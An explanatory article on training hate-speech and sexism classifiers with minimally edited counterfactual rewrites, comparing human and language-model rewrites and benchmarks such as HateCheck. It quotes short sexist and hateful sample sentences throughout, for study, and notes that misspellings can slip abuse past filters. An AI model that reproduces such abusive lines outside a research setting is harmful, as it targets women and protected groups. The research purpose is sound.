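# Rewriting abusive text to train hate-speech and sexism classifiers, and the ethics of flipping labels in one direction only

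## What abuse classifiers learn by accident, and what a rewrite is meant to correct

Hate-speech and sexism classifiers are programs that label a message harmful or harmless. Online platforms use them to decide which posts to remove or send to a human moderator, and social scientists use them to measure abuse in collections of text too large to read. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. Sexism is prejudice, stereotyping or discrimination based on sex. It need not contain an insult, as in "Men are better leaders than women."

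To build such a program, researchers collect messages, pay people to label each one, and run a procedure that adjusts the program until its output agrees with the labels as often as possible. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the program stores a number, called a weight, for each word in its vocabulary. It adds up the weights of the words in a message and flags the message if the total passes a threshold. Training raises the weights of words that appear mostly in harmful messages and lowers the rest. Larger models such as BERT, a neural network that Google first trained on a large amount of general text, also account for word order and context, but researchers still adjust them to match labelled messages.

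To see how well the result works, researchers hold back some labelled messages and compare the program's output with the labels. Here is an invented test of 1,000 messages:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Harmless messages | 80 | 720 | 800 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the classifier flags, here 80 out of 800, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful messages that it misses, here 50 out of 200, or 25%. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes, where F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For the harmful class, precision is 0.65 because 150 of the 230 flagged messages are harmful, and recall is 0.75 because the classifier catches 150 of the 200 harmful messages, so F1 is 0.70. The same calculation gives 0.92 for the harmless class,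 so macro F1 is 0.81, which some papers print as 81%. Accuracy would be a poor substitute because a program that flagged nothing would classify 80% of these messages correctly, though its macro F1 would be only 0.44.

A classifier's score also depends on where the test messages come from. An in-domain test uses messages from the same source as the training data, and an out-of-domain test uses messages from a different source. The gap between the two scores can be very large, which is why researchers began rewriting abusive text.

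### A sexism detector that looks for the word "mother"

Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Call me sexist, but*, tested a deliberately crude rule that calls a message sexist if it contains any word from a list of words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "waitress". They ran it on a combined set of tweets that earlier researchers had sorted into hostile sexism, benevolent sexism (flattering in tone, but treating women as in need of men's protection) and neither. The rule reached 73% macro F1, even though it ignored whether a tweet was contemptuous of women or merely mentioned them. It scored this well because the sexist and non-sexist tweets differed in topic, so a few words were enough to tell them apart.

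The topics differ because of how people collect abuse. By one estimate, between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, so a random sample contains little abuse to train on. Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy, whose 2016 collection supplied most of these tweets, therefore searched for terms likely to turn up abuse, which also brought in whatever people were arguing about. According to *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), most of the tweets labelled sexist concern an Australian television show. In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) found a second cluster about women as football commentators, and "commentator", "football" and "announcer" were among the four words most strongly associated with abuse. Two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets.

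Wiegand and his co-authors then trained a classifier on this collection and gave it 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive. They read the tweets themselves and judged at most 5% to be abusive, so the false positive rate was around 70%. These errors don't show up in an in-domain test, where the classifier had an F1 of 80.5. On five other datasets of abusive language, it scored between 53 and 62.

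A word like "football" is a shortcut feature because it correlates with a label in one dataset but isn't part of what the label means. Another example is "kat", which counted as evidence against sexism in a logistic regression that Samory and colleagues trained after relabelling the tweets. This happened because many tweets viciously abused a television host of that name in ways unrelated to her sex.

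The most harmful shortcuts are identity terms, words that name a group, such as "Muslims" or gendered words like "women". *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Park, Shin and Fung, 2018) reports a classifier that called "You are a good woman" sexist. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes one that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. The usual explanation is that words like "gay" are relatively frequent in the toxic part of the training data. One can't simply delete gendered words, as one might delete "football". They aren't enough to make a sentence sexist, but a classifier without access to them would miss much of the sexism it is meant to detect.

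One fix is to add harmless messages containing the words that the classifier wrongly treats as signs of abuse. Wiegand and colleagues recommend this for a dataset with only a few such words, and concede that the football tweets contain more than the ones they found. The method needs a list of these words, and nobody has a complete one.

### One sentence, edited as little as possible

A counterfactual rewrite, which does not require the list, is a text that someone has edited just enough to change its correct label. The unedited text is called the original. Samory and colleagues give the example "women are usually not as smart as men". Deleting "not" gives "women are usually as smart as men", which the researcher adds to the training data with the label "not sexist".

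In logistic regression, the two sentences' shared words add the same amount to both totals. The sentences differ only by the word "not", so the difference between the totals is exactly the weight of "not". However much weight "women" carries, only "not" can put the two sentences on opposite sides of the threshold.

The word "not" is no sign of sexism either. A second rewrite of the same original, "women are usually not as tall as men", keeps "not" and changes "smart". A program that weighs words one at a time can get all three sentences right only by treating both "not" and "smart" as marks of sexism, which would make it misclassify other text. A model that represents combinations of words can instead learn to recognize the claim that women are less intelligent than men. So the method relies on many pairs with varied edits, and on a model that can represent what those edits have in common.

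The idea of training on such pairs comes from work on film reviews. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to turn favourable reviews into unfavourable ones and the reverse, with no needless changes. They noted that researchers kept criticising classifiers for relying on "spurious" patterns, although ordinary statistical learning distinguishes patterns only by whether they help to predict the label, and spurious ones do. The paper uses causal reasoning to define a feature as spurious if changing it would not change the correct label. An editor who changes only what the new label requires therefore separates the words that determine the label from the spurious ones, without having to name any of them.

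Their linear classifiers had learned to treat "romantic" as a sign of praise and "horror" as a sign of a bad review. The editors left those words alone, and both lost their weight once the rewrites were added to the training data. If every original has one rewrite, a word that survives the edit appears once under each label, so it doesn't help predict the label. A linear classifier trained on 1,700 unedited reviews correctly labeled about 80% of unedited test reviews but only 51% of rewritten ones, which is about chance. BERT fell only from 87% to 82%. Its earlier training on general text had probably already reduced its reliance on many of these shortcuts, so rewrites have less to correct in newer models than in simple ones.

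Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, used nearly the same kind of edit to improve tests. When researchers split one collection at random into training and test messages, any gap in the collection appears in both parts, so a simple rule that exploits the gap scores well. Gardner and colleagues proposed that dataset builders also make slightly altered versions of some test items, usually so that the label changes. A model passes only if it labels the original and all its altered versions correctly. On ten datasets, models did markedly worse on these contrast sets than on the original tests, by up to 25%. The literature now often uses "contrast set" and "counterfactually augmented data" for the same thing, but Gardner and colleagues deliberately kept theirs out of training, since a model could learn new shortcuts from the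 edits themselves. This is a real possibility, since Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT could tell a rewritten review from an original 77% of the time.

### Three kinds of edit that share two names

"Adversarial" and "counterfactual" augmentation can each refer to quite different edits, and a reader who mixes them up will misread the results.

The main subject here is label-flipping edits, which change a message's meaning and therefore its correct label. All counterfactual rewrites are label-flipping edits. A flip to harmless removes the sexism or hate from a text, and a flip to harmful adds it to a harmless text.

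Disguising an abusive message changes how it looks but not its label. Someone who writes "I haet" for "I hate", or puts spaces between the letters of "kill", is trying to get the abuse past a filter. Security researchers call such inputs adversarial examples, and Gardner and colleagues describe them as almost the methodological opposite of contrast sets. Confusingly, Samory and colleagues use the same term for their rewrites that flip the label.

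A group-name swap replaces a word for one group with a word for another, such as "gay" with "straight" or "he" with "she", and keeps the label. Garg and colleagues call this "counterfactual augmentation" and use it as a fairness method. They acknowledge that the label should sometimes change, because "That's so gay" is an insult and "That's so straight" is not.

Flips and swaps can teach a classifier opposite things about the same word. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Females should not commentate on sport", which an editor changed to "AI should not commentate on sport". Training on that pair teaches the classifier to associate the gendered word with sexism. Training on a swap of "females" for "males", with the label unchanged, would teach it to ignore which of the two words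 appears. The logistic regression of Samory and colleagues, who had only flips to harmless to add, shows a trace of the first effect. After they added the rewrites to the training data, "kat" was no longer among the five strongest signs of a non-sexist tweet, but the weight of "girl" as a sign of sexism rose from 2.94 to 3.28, and that of "man" from 2.05 to 2.80.

### HateCheck

Finding errors of this sort requires harmless messages that look like abuse, and ordinary test sets contain few of them. Röttger and colleagues built HateCheck for this purpose, with 3,728 short test messages in 29 functional tests that each isolate one ability a classifier should have. They chose the tests from a list of 59, which they drew from earlier research and interviews with 21 staff at 16 organisations that work on online hate.

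Eighteen of the tests contain hateful messages: threats, slurs, dehumanising descriptions, hate phrased as a question, and five kinds of disguised spelling. The other eleven contain harmless messages, each written as a minimal contrast to a hateful case. For example, "I love immigrants" is paired with "I hate immigrants". Other harmless messages negate the hate ("No Muslim deserves to die"), quote it to condemn it, or direct it at an object, such as cauliflower. The team generated most messages from templates with a slot for the name of one of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators judged every message. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the team dropped the message and everything else from the same template.

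Of the 3,728 messages, 2,563 (69%) are hateful, a far higher share than on any real platform. A program that flagged every message would be 69% accurate, so the separate error rates for hateful and harmless messages are more informative than overall accuracy. In December 2020, Perspective, Google's commercial moderation tool, caught 90% of the hateful messages but also flagged 52% of the harmless ones, including nearly all of those that negated a hateful statement.

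Those scores are several years old, but some language models still have the weakness they exposed. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested three openly available models on messages that quote hate to condemn it, and reported average error rates of 94% for Llama-3, 77% for Mistral and 85% for Flan-T5. Researchers have also adapted the test design to other languages, ten of them in *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) and several from Southeast Asia in *SEAHateCheck* (2026).

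A good score on HateCheck shows only that a classifier lacks the particular weaknesses HateCheck tests for, as Röttger and colleagues themselves stress. The messages are short, in English and without surrounding conversation. There are also few test cases for sexism. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) kept the cases about women that contain a gendered word, which left 373 sexist messages and 136 harmless ones. With only 136 harmless messages, each one wrongly flagged raises the false positive rate by about 0.7 percentage points.

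The sexism rewrites that Samory and colleagues published all turn sexist text into harmless text, so training on them alone is one-directional augmentation. Does a classifier also need rewrites that turn harmless text into harmful text (two-directional augmentation)? If it does, is the gain worth having people or language models write new abuse?

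## Having people write the rewrites

A wrongly labelled rewrite can do more damage than an ordinary labelling mistake. Training teaches the classifier that the edited words explain the new label, so if the edit hasn't removed the sexism, the classifier learns a distinction that doesn't exist. Anyone who collects rewrites therefore has to decide beforehand what counts as sexist or hateful, and check afterwards whether each edit worked.

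Sen and colleagues used two collections of hand-written rewrites in their 2021 experiments on abuse. Crowdworkers produced the first by making sexist tweets harmless, and trained annotators produced the second by rewriting hateful text as non-hateful and vice versa.

### Crowdworkers edit sexist tweets

Samory and colleagues started with questionnaires that psychologists have used since the 1930s to measure sexist attitudes. These ask people how far they agree with statements, for example that a woman should take care not to seem cleverer than the man she is dating. The team gathered 941 statements from 29 questionnaires. They removed 72 duplicates and 105 others that were overly sexual or suited only one country, one religion or readers of one sex. Of the 764 that remained, 536 were sexist and 228 expressed the opposite view.

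Five crowdworkers then judged each statement, and the majority agreed with the questionnaires on 743 of the 764. Most of the other 21 expressed benevolent sexism or sexism against men. Crowdworkers also checked the edited tweets later, so they may have missed the same kinds of sexism there.

To turn the statements into a codebook, an author trained in social psychology reviewed the seven core questionnaires and found four kinds of sexist content:

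- rules about how women or men ought to behave
- stereotypes and comparisons between the sexes
- approval of inequality
- denial that inequality exists, or rejection of feminism

When crowdworkers sorted the 91 sexist statements from those questionnaires, a majority chose the same category for 78 of them, and that choice matched the author's for 63. The choices matched almost perfectly for the first two categories but only about half the time for the last two. These mismatches matter little for a classifier that only separates sexist from non-sexist text, since the workers judged just one of the 91 statements not sexist.

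Questionnaires contain politely worded opinions, but much online sexism takes other forms. Someone who writes "who asked you? Stupid bitch" has stated no belief about women. The team therefore added three categories for phrasing: abusive because of the target's sex, abusive for some other reason, and civil. Raters judge content and phrasing separately, and a message counts as sexist if either is.

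The raters came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They had to be in the United States, have more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 99%, and label four out of five test sentences correctly. Five raters judged each message, and the team labelled it sexist if at least three did. The messages were the questionnaire statements, samples of the tweets that earlier researchers had sorted into hostile sexism, benevolent sexism and neither, and a new set of tweets containing the phrase "call me sexist, but". The team cut that phrase before showing anyone the tweets, because a pilot study had found that it led people to expect sexism in what followed.

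Under the new ratings, only 278 of 678 tweets labeled "hostile" and 183 of 678 labeled "benevolent" still counted as sexist. If the team had trusted the old labels, they would have asked people to remove sexism from 895 tweets that didn't contain any.

Workers then saw a sexist message, along with the raters' reason for calling it sexist, and had to change it as little as possible so that it was no longer sexist and still made sense. Before starting, they saw guidelines and examples, and the team told them to leave non-sexist sentences alone. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) closely followed these instructions when they later wrote prompts for language models. Their prompt includes an example tweet that calls it weird when girls have ugly handwriting or boys have good handwriting. The recommended edit keeps both girls and boys, and says it is nice when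 either have beautiful handwriting. An edit that reduces the tweet to a remark about "people" with ugly handwriting changes more than necessary.

The yield differed a great deal between sources:

| Source | Messages rated | Judged sexist | Sexist messages with a rewrite | Rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Benevolent" tweets | 678 | 183 | 183 | 396 |
| "Hostile" tweets | 678 | 278 | 275 | 567 |
| Tweets labelled neither | 678 | 8 | 8 | 21 |
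| "Call me sexist, but" tweets | 1,280 | 773 | 765 | 1,134 |
| Questionnaire statements | 764 | 536 | 72 | 129 |

Workers managed to rewrite 1,231 of the 1,242 sexist tweets, many of them more than once. So a small edit can make nearly every sexist tweet non-sexist, at least in the editor's judgment.

Finally, the team had the rewrites rated in the same way as the originals and discarded the 2.3% that raters still found sexist. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, raters' agreement about content rose from 0.62 for the originals to 0.86 for the rewrites, and their agreement about phrasing rose from 0.82 to 0.96, so most rewrites were apparently clear cases. However, raters who overlook benevolent sexism in a questionnaire would probably also overlook it in a rewrite, so the true failure rate may be higher than 2.3%.

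The ratings covered only sexism, not the size of the edits. Sen and colleagues later found that the sexism rewrites differ from their originals by 2.4 words on average, so the workers seem to have followed the instruction to keep edits small. For ethical reasons, the team that set the task asked workers only to make sexist text harmless, not the reverse. A thesis, *Generating a non-sexist corpus through gamification for automatic sexism detection*, describes a web game called UnSexistifyIt in which players do the same task, also in that direction only.

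### Trained annotators edit hate speech in both directions

For *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) hired twenty annotators instead of using crowdworkers. Each attended a half-day training session, at least one individual session and a short meeting every working day, and two experts in online hate supervised the project. Between September 2020 and January 2021, the annotators wrote 41,255 texts without pasting in posts they had found online, and 54% of the texts are hateful.

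The team used a definition of hate similar to HateCheck's and gave the annotators a list of 29 identities to focus on. From the second round, annotators also recorded which group each hateful text targeted and what type of hate it was. The types were open insults, subtler animosity, threats, dehumanisation, and support for hateful people, organisations or events.

The team first trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on 468,928 messages from eleven existing datasets. Over four rounds, annotators then tried to write texts that the classifier would mislabel, and they saw its label for each text immediately. In the first round, it mislabelled 54.7% of their texts. The team then added the new texts to the training data, retrained the classifier and had the annotators repeat the task with the improved version.

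Annotators got more guidance in the later rounds. For round 2, the team listed 22 kinds of text likely to fool a classifier, such as a harmless complaint about a cup or hate phrased as a rhetorical question. In round 3, annotators looked for real hateful posts and altered them substantially before entering them. In round 4, each annotator also specialised in one target group and looked for both hateful texts and difficult harmless texts about that group.

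The rewrites come from rounds 2 to 4. In each of these rounds half of the texts are new and the other half are edits, which makes about 15,000 edits in all. While editing, annotators did not see how the classifier responded. They followed four rules:

1. The edited text must be realistic.
2. It must firmly meet the definition of its new label and, if it is hateful, of its type.
3. The edits should be as varied as possible in their targets, their types of hate and their methods.
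4. The annotator should change as little as the other three rules allow.

Small changes were half of the task that Samory and colleagues set, but they came last here. The hate-speech edits that Sen and colleagues measured are accordingly larger, averaging 6.7 words, although the originals may also have been longer. Their training set from this collection is nearly balanced, with 6,503 flips to harmless and 5,759 to harmful.

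A second annotator marked every edit as correct or incorrect, or flagged it if it seemed unrealistic or had the wrong type or target. One objection was enough to send an edit to an expert. Three to five annotators checked each new text that had fooled the classifier, and an expert reviewed it if at least two of them objected. Across the three rounds, experts reviewed 2,708 texts, or 9%.

The checkers agreed less as the material became more realistic. On the new texts, Krippendorff's alpha (another measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.815 in round 2, 0.55 in round 3 and 0.52 in round 4. If people can't agree whether an original is hateful, it is also unclear which way an editor should flip it.

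After finishing the paper, the team found that 18 of the 15,000 edits had the same recorded label as their originals. That count would not include any edits that an annotator wrongly gave the opposite label, which only the second annotator could have caught.

Round 2 also revealed problems that checking individual labels would not have caught. Some annotators wrote to a template, "[Identity] are [negative attribute]", and changed only the group. They did this partly to cover many groups, and partly because a sentence that fooled the classifier about one group would often fool it about others. But a classifier quickly learns near-identical sentences and gains little else from them, so Vidgen and colleagues banned templates. Other annotators wrote unnatural sentences to fit the kind of text they were assigned, so the team put more emphasis on realism.

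The third problem was that a classifier partly learned how particular annotators write. It scored well in round 2 when the same annotators had written both the training and the test texts, but its score dropped substantially when the team tested it on texts by annotators held out of the training data. Since then, about half of each test set has come from annotators who wrote none of the training texts. This makes the test fairer but leaves the annotators' writing habits in the training data, and a pool of twenty people can only partly dilute them.

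### What editors change

People can make a hateful or sexist sentence harmless in several ways, which keep different words from the original. The graffiti example below comes from Sen and colleagues, the one about height from Samory and colleagues, and the rest from Vidgen and colleagues.

| What the editor does | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the target | "black people" becomes "the local council" | The attack |
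| Changes the claim | women are "not as tall as men" instead of "not as smart" | The group and the comparison |
| Changes the sentiment | "It's wonderful having gay people round here" | The group |
| Negates the claim | "Muslims are not a threat to the UK" | Nearly everything |
| Quotes the text to condemn it | A complaint about "awful" graffiti that reads "[identity] stink" | The whole original |

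As with the film reviews, a word that stays in the text after the edit no longer indicates the label. Four of these methods keep the name of the group, which weakens its association with abuse. Changing the target strengthens that association, as the increased weight of "girl" suggested. If nearly all editors change the target, the rewrites may reinforce the association they were supposed to remove.

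Sen and colleagues measured how often editors had done so. They call an edit construct-driven if it changes the words for the subject of the abuse, which are gendered words for sexism and identity terms for hate speech. All other edits are construct-agnostic, such as adding "not", which can flip the label of a film review as easily as that of a sexist tweet. To classify the edits automatically, they listed the words that the editor had added or removed in each rewrite and looked them up in ready-made lists.

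| Words added or removed | Share of sexism edits | Share of hate-speech edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gendered words | 79% | 21% |
| Identity terms | 15% | 23% |
| Emotion words | 18% | 55% |
| Negations | 10% | 16% |
| Hedges such as "perhaps" | 1% | 13% |

An edit can be counted in more than one row, so the columns add up to more than 100%. By this count, 79% of the sexism edits are construct-driven, compared with 23% of the hate-speech edits.

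Samory and colleagues' workers usually deleted the gendered word. In one case "its a Woman's role" became "its a coworker's role", which is no longer sexist but means little. This is the quickest reliable method for a worker paid by the edit, even though the method recommended in the handwriting example is different. Vidgen and colleagues' annotators had instructions to vary their methods. They also rewrote harmless text to make it harmful, and a neutral sentence that already names a group may need only a hostile word to become hateful, which probably explains some of the 55%.

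The 23% figure is probably too low. Sen and colleagues took their identity terms from Hatebase, a database of hateful terms and slurs, so replacing an ordinary name like "immigrants" may not have counted. When they checked 100 pairs by hand, including film reviews as well as abuse, the method was right in 89, and its misses included misspelled slurs. They also counted gendered words separately, although women are the second most frequent target in the hate-speech collection. Adding every edit to a gendered word would raise the share to 44% at most, still far below the 79% for sexism, so the contrast between the two collections is real, though its exact size depends on the word lists.

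### What counts as harmless after an edit

Changing the target flips the label only under some definitions of sexism and hate speech. In the rewrite "AI should not commentate on sport", the demand for exclusion remains, and it counts as harmless only because software has no sex. In Sen and colleagues' hate-speech example, "Lets talk about the antithesis of hard work: immigrants", the editor replaced "immigrants" with "my brother". The writer is still calling someone lazy, but no longer for belonging to a protected group.

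"Harmless" here means only "not sexist" or "not hateful". Vidgen and colleagues give "he is such a waste of space. I hope he dies" as an example of text that isn't hateful. Samory and colleagues have a separate category for abuse that isn't sexist. These labels are correct for a researcher who wants to measure sexism or hate speech. A platform that also removes personal insults can't reuse them unchanged, because they would train its classifier to let such insults through. Perspective rates whether a comment is rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion, and the example from Vidgen and colleagues might well qualify.

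The two teams also disagree about who can be a target. Vidgen and colleagues use "hate" only for attacks on vulnerable, marginalised or discriminated-against groups, and exclude attacks on men, white people and heterosexuals. Samory and colleagues count stereotypes about men as sexism because, they argue, gender roles create expectations of men too, though they explicitly reject the idea of "reverse sexism" as a backlash against feminism. The instructions that Sen and colleagues adapted give "men should not cry" as an example of a sexist message.

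If an editor replaces "women" with "men" in a hostile generalisation, the edit successfully flips the label to harmless under Vidgen and colleagues' rules but fails under Samory and colleagues' rules. Each rule can be defended, but anyone who merged the two collections would be training a classifier on labels based on conflicting rules.

Samory and colleagues point out that whether people find a remark sexist depends on who says it to whom, and what they think the speaker meant. Their raters saw each message alone. A rewrite that looks harmless on its own could still be sexist as a reply to a particular woman, and rating it again the same way wouldn't reveal that.

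### GAHD, a German dataset with an expert check on every edit

Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, adapted Vidgen and colleagues' procedure to German. Their dataset, GAHD, contains 10,996 texts, of which 42.4% are hate speech. Nine annotators wrote or checked the texts between July and November 2023. The researchers were concerned that individual annotators have limited creativity, so they gave them a different kind of help in each round after the first. In round 2 the annotators checked machine translations of Vidgen and colleagues' English texts. In round 3 they checked newspaper sentences that the classifier had flagged as hateful, nearly all of them wrongly.

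In round 4, the researchers ran the classifier on everything collected so far and picked out the texts it misclassified or classified with low confidence. Each annotator received about 300 of these and edited them to flip the label, from harmful to harmless or the reverse. Annotators could also dispute the existing label, flag a text, or skip one that was unsuitable for editing. They wrote 1,253 rewrites, of which about 460 flipped the label to harmful and about 790 flipped it to harmless. They disputed 132 labels and flagged 154 texts.

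An expert then checked every rewrite, whereas Vidgen and colleagues' experts saw only those that drew an objection. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The option to dispute a label is an improvement because it catches mislabelled originals before anyone rewrites them. A disadvantage is that the choice of originals depends on the weaknesses of one classifier, which other classifiers may not share.

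Goldzycher and colleagues also had to revise their definition of hate speech as they went along. Like Vidgen and colleagues, they limit the definition to marginalised groups, but they include poor people, which is unusual. In the first round, annotators disagreed about whether the definition covered all migrants, including Americans and French people living in a German-speaking country. The researchers decided that it covers only migrant groups with a history of marginalisation or discrimination there. They also decided that a vague call for violence is hate speech if the wording indicates that the target is a marginalised group, even if it doesn't name one. An expert then rechecked the whole first round and adjusted its labels to fit the new rules.

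Some first-round texts quoted hate speech without showing what the writer thought of it, and the label depends on the writer's attitude. The researchers therefore also asked annotators to include subtle hints of that attitude. Anyone who uses quotation to flip a label needs such hints too, because quotation marks alone don't make an abusive sentence harmless.

Even trained annotators found these rules hard to apply. In round 3 they labelled 87 newspaper sentences as hate speech, and an expert overruled them on 40. Those mistakes came from one annotator, who had mostly mislabelled attacks on unprotected groups and hate speech that the newspaper reported without endorsing. An annotator who made the same mistakes while editing would reject valid rewrites from hateful to harmless, both those that redirect the attack at an unprotected group and those that quote the hate speech without endorsing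 it.

The decision in GAHD to keep unclear texts as examples of harmless text is harder to defend. Annotators had flagged a number of texts as incomplete or too vague to understand, including one that translates as "She Christmas month." The researchers reasoned that a sentence without a clear meaning can't be hate speech. This is correct by their definition, but Vidgen and colleagues' rule about realism would have excluded such texts from the rewrites. If there were many of them, a classifier could learn that garbled writing is a sign of harmlessness, which would help people get abuse past a filter by misspelling it.

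## Having language models write the rewrites

Paying people to edit abusive messages one at a time is slow and expensive. For *People Make Better Edits*, Sen and colleagues spent a total of $162 to have ChatGPT generate about 40,000 rewrites and label about 100,000 test messages. When rewrites are that cheap, the main question is how many of them have the intended label. The study is from 2023 and used GPT-3.5-turbo, which newer models have overtaken, but it is still the most direct comparison of human and machine rewrites of abusive text.

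### Three language models against human editors

Sen and colleagues took the rewrites made by Samory and colleagues' crowdworkers and Vidgen and colleagues' annotators, and had three models, Polyjuice, Flan-T5 and ChatGPT, edit the same original texts. Polyjuice is a version of GPT-2 that makes general-purpose edits, such as negating a sentence or replacing a word, without targeting a particular label. Flan-T5 is a small, openly available model that follows written instructions. The prompts for Flan-T5 and ChatGPT followed the crowdworkers' instructions, but the sexism prompt printed in the paper's appendix is an instruction to remove "hatespeech". If the models were given that wording, they may have left some polite stereotypes unchanged, since few people would call those hate speech.

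The researchers dropped empty replies, unchanged texts and any refusals they recognised, and kept one rewrite per original. This is what remained:

| Source of the rewrites | Sexist to harmless (1,244 originals) | Hateful to harmless (6,503 originals) | Harmless to hateful (5,759 originals) | Average words changed (sexism / hate speech) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 648 | 6,503 | 5,759 | 2.4 / 6.7 |
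| Polyjuice | 691 | 3,277 | 3,381 | 1.7 / 1.7 |
| Flan-T5 | 1,141 | 6,065 | 5,130 | 2.6 / 2.6 |
| ChatGPT | 1,242 | 6,409 | 5,679 | 11.6 / 14.5 |

They then trained RoBERTa classifiers on originals alone, on originals plus rewrites from one source, and on originals plus a random mixture of rewrites from all four sources. Every training set for a task was the same size. In the sets that included rewrites, they made up half the examples for hate speech and a quarter for sexism, where the only rewrites available turned sexist text into harmless text. The researchers gave every machine rewrite the opposite label to its original without checking it, because checking would have taken much of the labour that automation is meant to save.

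The researchers trained each classifier five times and tested it in-domain, on HateCheck, and on three outside datasets for sexism or four for hate speech. Human rewrites lowered the in-domain score but raised the score on nearly every outside dataset. On outside data, human rewrites gave the best macro F1 for hate speech, while the mixture of human and machine rewrites did best for sexism. ChatGPT's rewrites came close to the human ones, but those from Polyjuice and Flan-T5 gave poor results. Repeating the experiment with two other kinds of classifier produced much the same pattern.

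They checked these rankings with McNemar's test, which compares two classifiers on the messages that only one of them gets right. The differences were significant in every run for hate speech. For sexism, they were significant in all but one run, in which the mixture did not clearly differ from ChatGPT's rewrites alone. With tens of thousands of test messages, even a small difference can be significant, so these tests are better evidence for the order of the methods than for the size of the differences.

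The mixture did best for sexism, which is odd because it included rewrites from Polyjuice and Flan-T5. Variety may be one reason, since Samory and colleagues' crowdworkers mostly deleted the gendered word, while Polyjuice and Flan-T5 often changed something else.

The researchers also had ChatGPT label the test messages directly, and it often beat the trained classifiers. But it did poorly on a 2023 sexism dataset released after ChatGPT's launch. ChatGPT may have been trained on the older datasets, so its scores on those are hard to interpret.

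### Rewrites that do not change the label

Two of the researchers labelled 100 rewrites per model for each task without looking at the originals. They gave 57% of the sexism rewrites and 70% of the hate-speech rewrites the same label as the original. For ChatGPT, the rate was 14% for sexism and 42% for hate speech, so for Polyjuice and Flan-T5 combined it was about 79% and 84%. Each ChatGPT figure comes from only 100 texts, so sampling error alone is about 7 points for sexism and 10 for hate speech. By comparison, Samory and colleagues' raters rejected 2.3% of the crowdworkers' edits.

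In a typical failure, Flan-T5 rewrote "Men are more willing to take risks than women" as "Men are less willing to take risks than women". The original was sexist because it attributed a temperament to each sex, and the rewrite does that too. "Men are as willing to take risks as women" would have worked, changing only two words and keeping both gendered words. Training on Flan-T5's version with the label "not sexist" teaches the classifier that reversing a stereotype makes it harmless.

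Swapping "more" for "less" in a film review often flips the label because it turns praise into criticism, but reversing a stereotype usually produces another stereotype. This may be why general-purpose edits work so badly on sexism. Polyjuice, for example, turned "women should not cut men's hair" into a rule that men shouldn't.

ChatGPT tended to change too much. It rewrote "Women have more intuition than men" as "People have different levels of intuition regardless of gender", which is harmless but drops both gendered words and reads like a statement of principle. Like the crowdworkers' deletions, such edits strengthen the link between the word "women" and sexism. They may also teach a classifier to treat general remarks about equality as a sign that a text is harmless.

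The hate-speech rewrites go both ways, while the sexism rewrites go only towards harmless. Sen and colleagues don't report failures separately for each direction, so we can't tell whether direction explains the higher failure rate for hate speech. If ChatGPT failed to remove hate as rarely as it failed to remove sexism, in 14% of cases, the overall 42% failure rate for hate speech would mean that roughly three quarters of its flips to harmful failed. But hate speech may also be harder to edit in both directions.

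### Edit distance and PVI as screens

Checking thousands of rewrites by hand is expensive, so an automatic screen would help. The simplest is edit distance, the smallest number of word insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn the original into the rewrite. It is 1 for Flan-T5's sentence about risk and 7 for ChatGPT's sentence about intuition.

A large distance between the original and the rewrite is a good warning that the model has changed more than it needed to, but a small distance is little evidence of whether the label has changed. On sexist texts, Flan-T5 changed 2.6 words on average and people changed 2.4, yet most of Flan-T5's rewrites failed.

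Pointwise V-information, or PVI, measures how much a text helps a particular kind of model to predict its label. To calculate it, researchers train one copy of a classifier normally and another on the labels alone, with the text left blank. The score for a text is

PVI = log₂ p(label, given the text) − log₂ p(label, given no text)

If half the training texts are harmful, the copy that sees no text gives each label a probability of about one half, and the second logarithm is −1. A text then scores about 1 if the classifier predicts its label with certainty, 0 if the text doesn't help, and below 0 if it points to the wrong label. Flan-T5's sentence about risk scored −1.91, so the classifier gave "not sexist" a probability of about 13%.

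Very low PVI scores often indicate a wrong label, and Sen and colleagues suggest using them to find failed rewrites. Their own examples show that this can flag good rewrites and miss bad ones. "Women sportscasters don't bug me", which Flan-T5 made by adding the negation, scored −1.66 with the label "not sexist", although that label seems right. The classifier had probably learned to associate women in sports broadcasting with sexism, and training on rewrites like this one could correct that. A ChatGPT rewrite that called the coronavirus a "filthy disease" scored 1.01 with the label "hateful", which is wrong because a disease is not a protected group. The five highest-scoring hateful rewrites all contain the word "filthy", which the classifier had evidently learned to rely on.

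A regression on the scores showed the same problem more generally. Other things being equal, rewrites that deleted a gendered word had a PVI 0.14 higher, and those that added one had a PVI 0.25 lower. Keeping only high-scoring rewrites would therefore favour edits that strengthen the link between gendered words and sexism. ChatGPT's hate-speech rewrites also tended to score higher than the human ones, yet classifiers trained on them performed worse. PVI is more useful for deciding which rewrites people should check first than for discarding any automatically.

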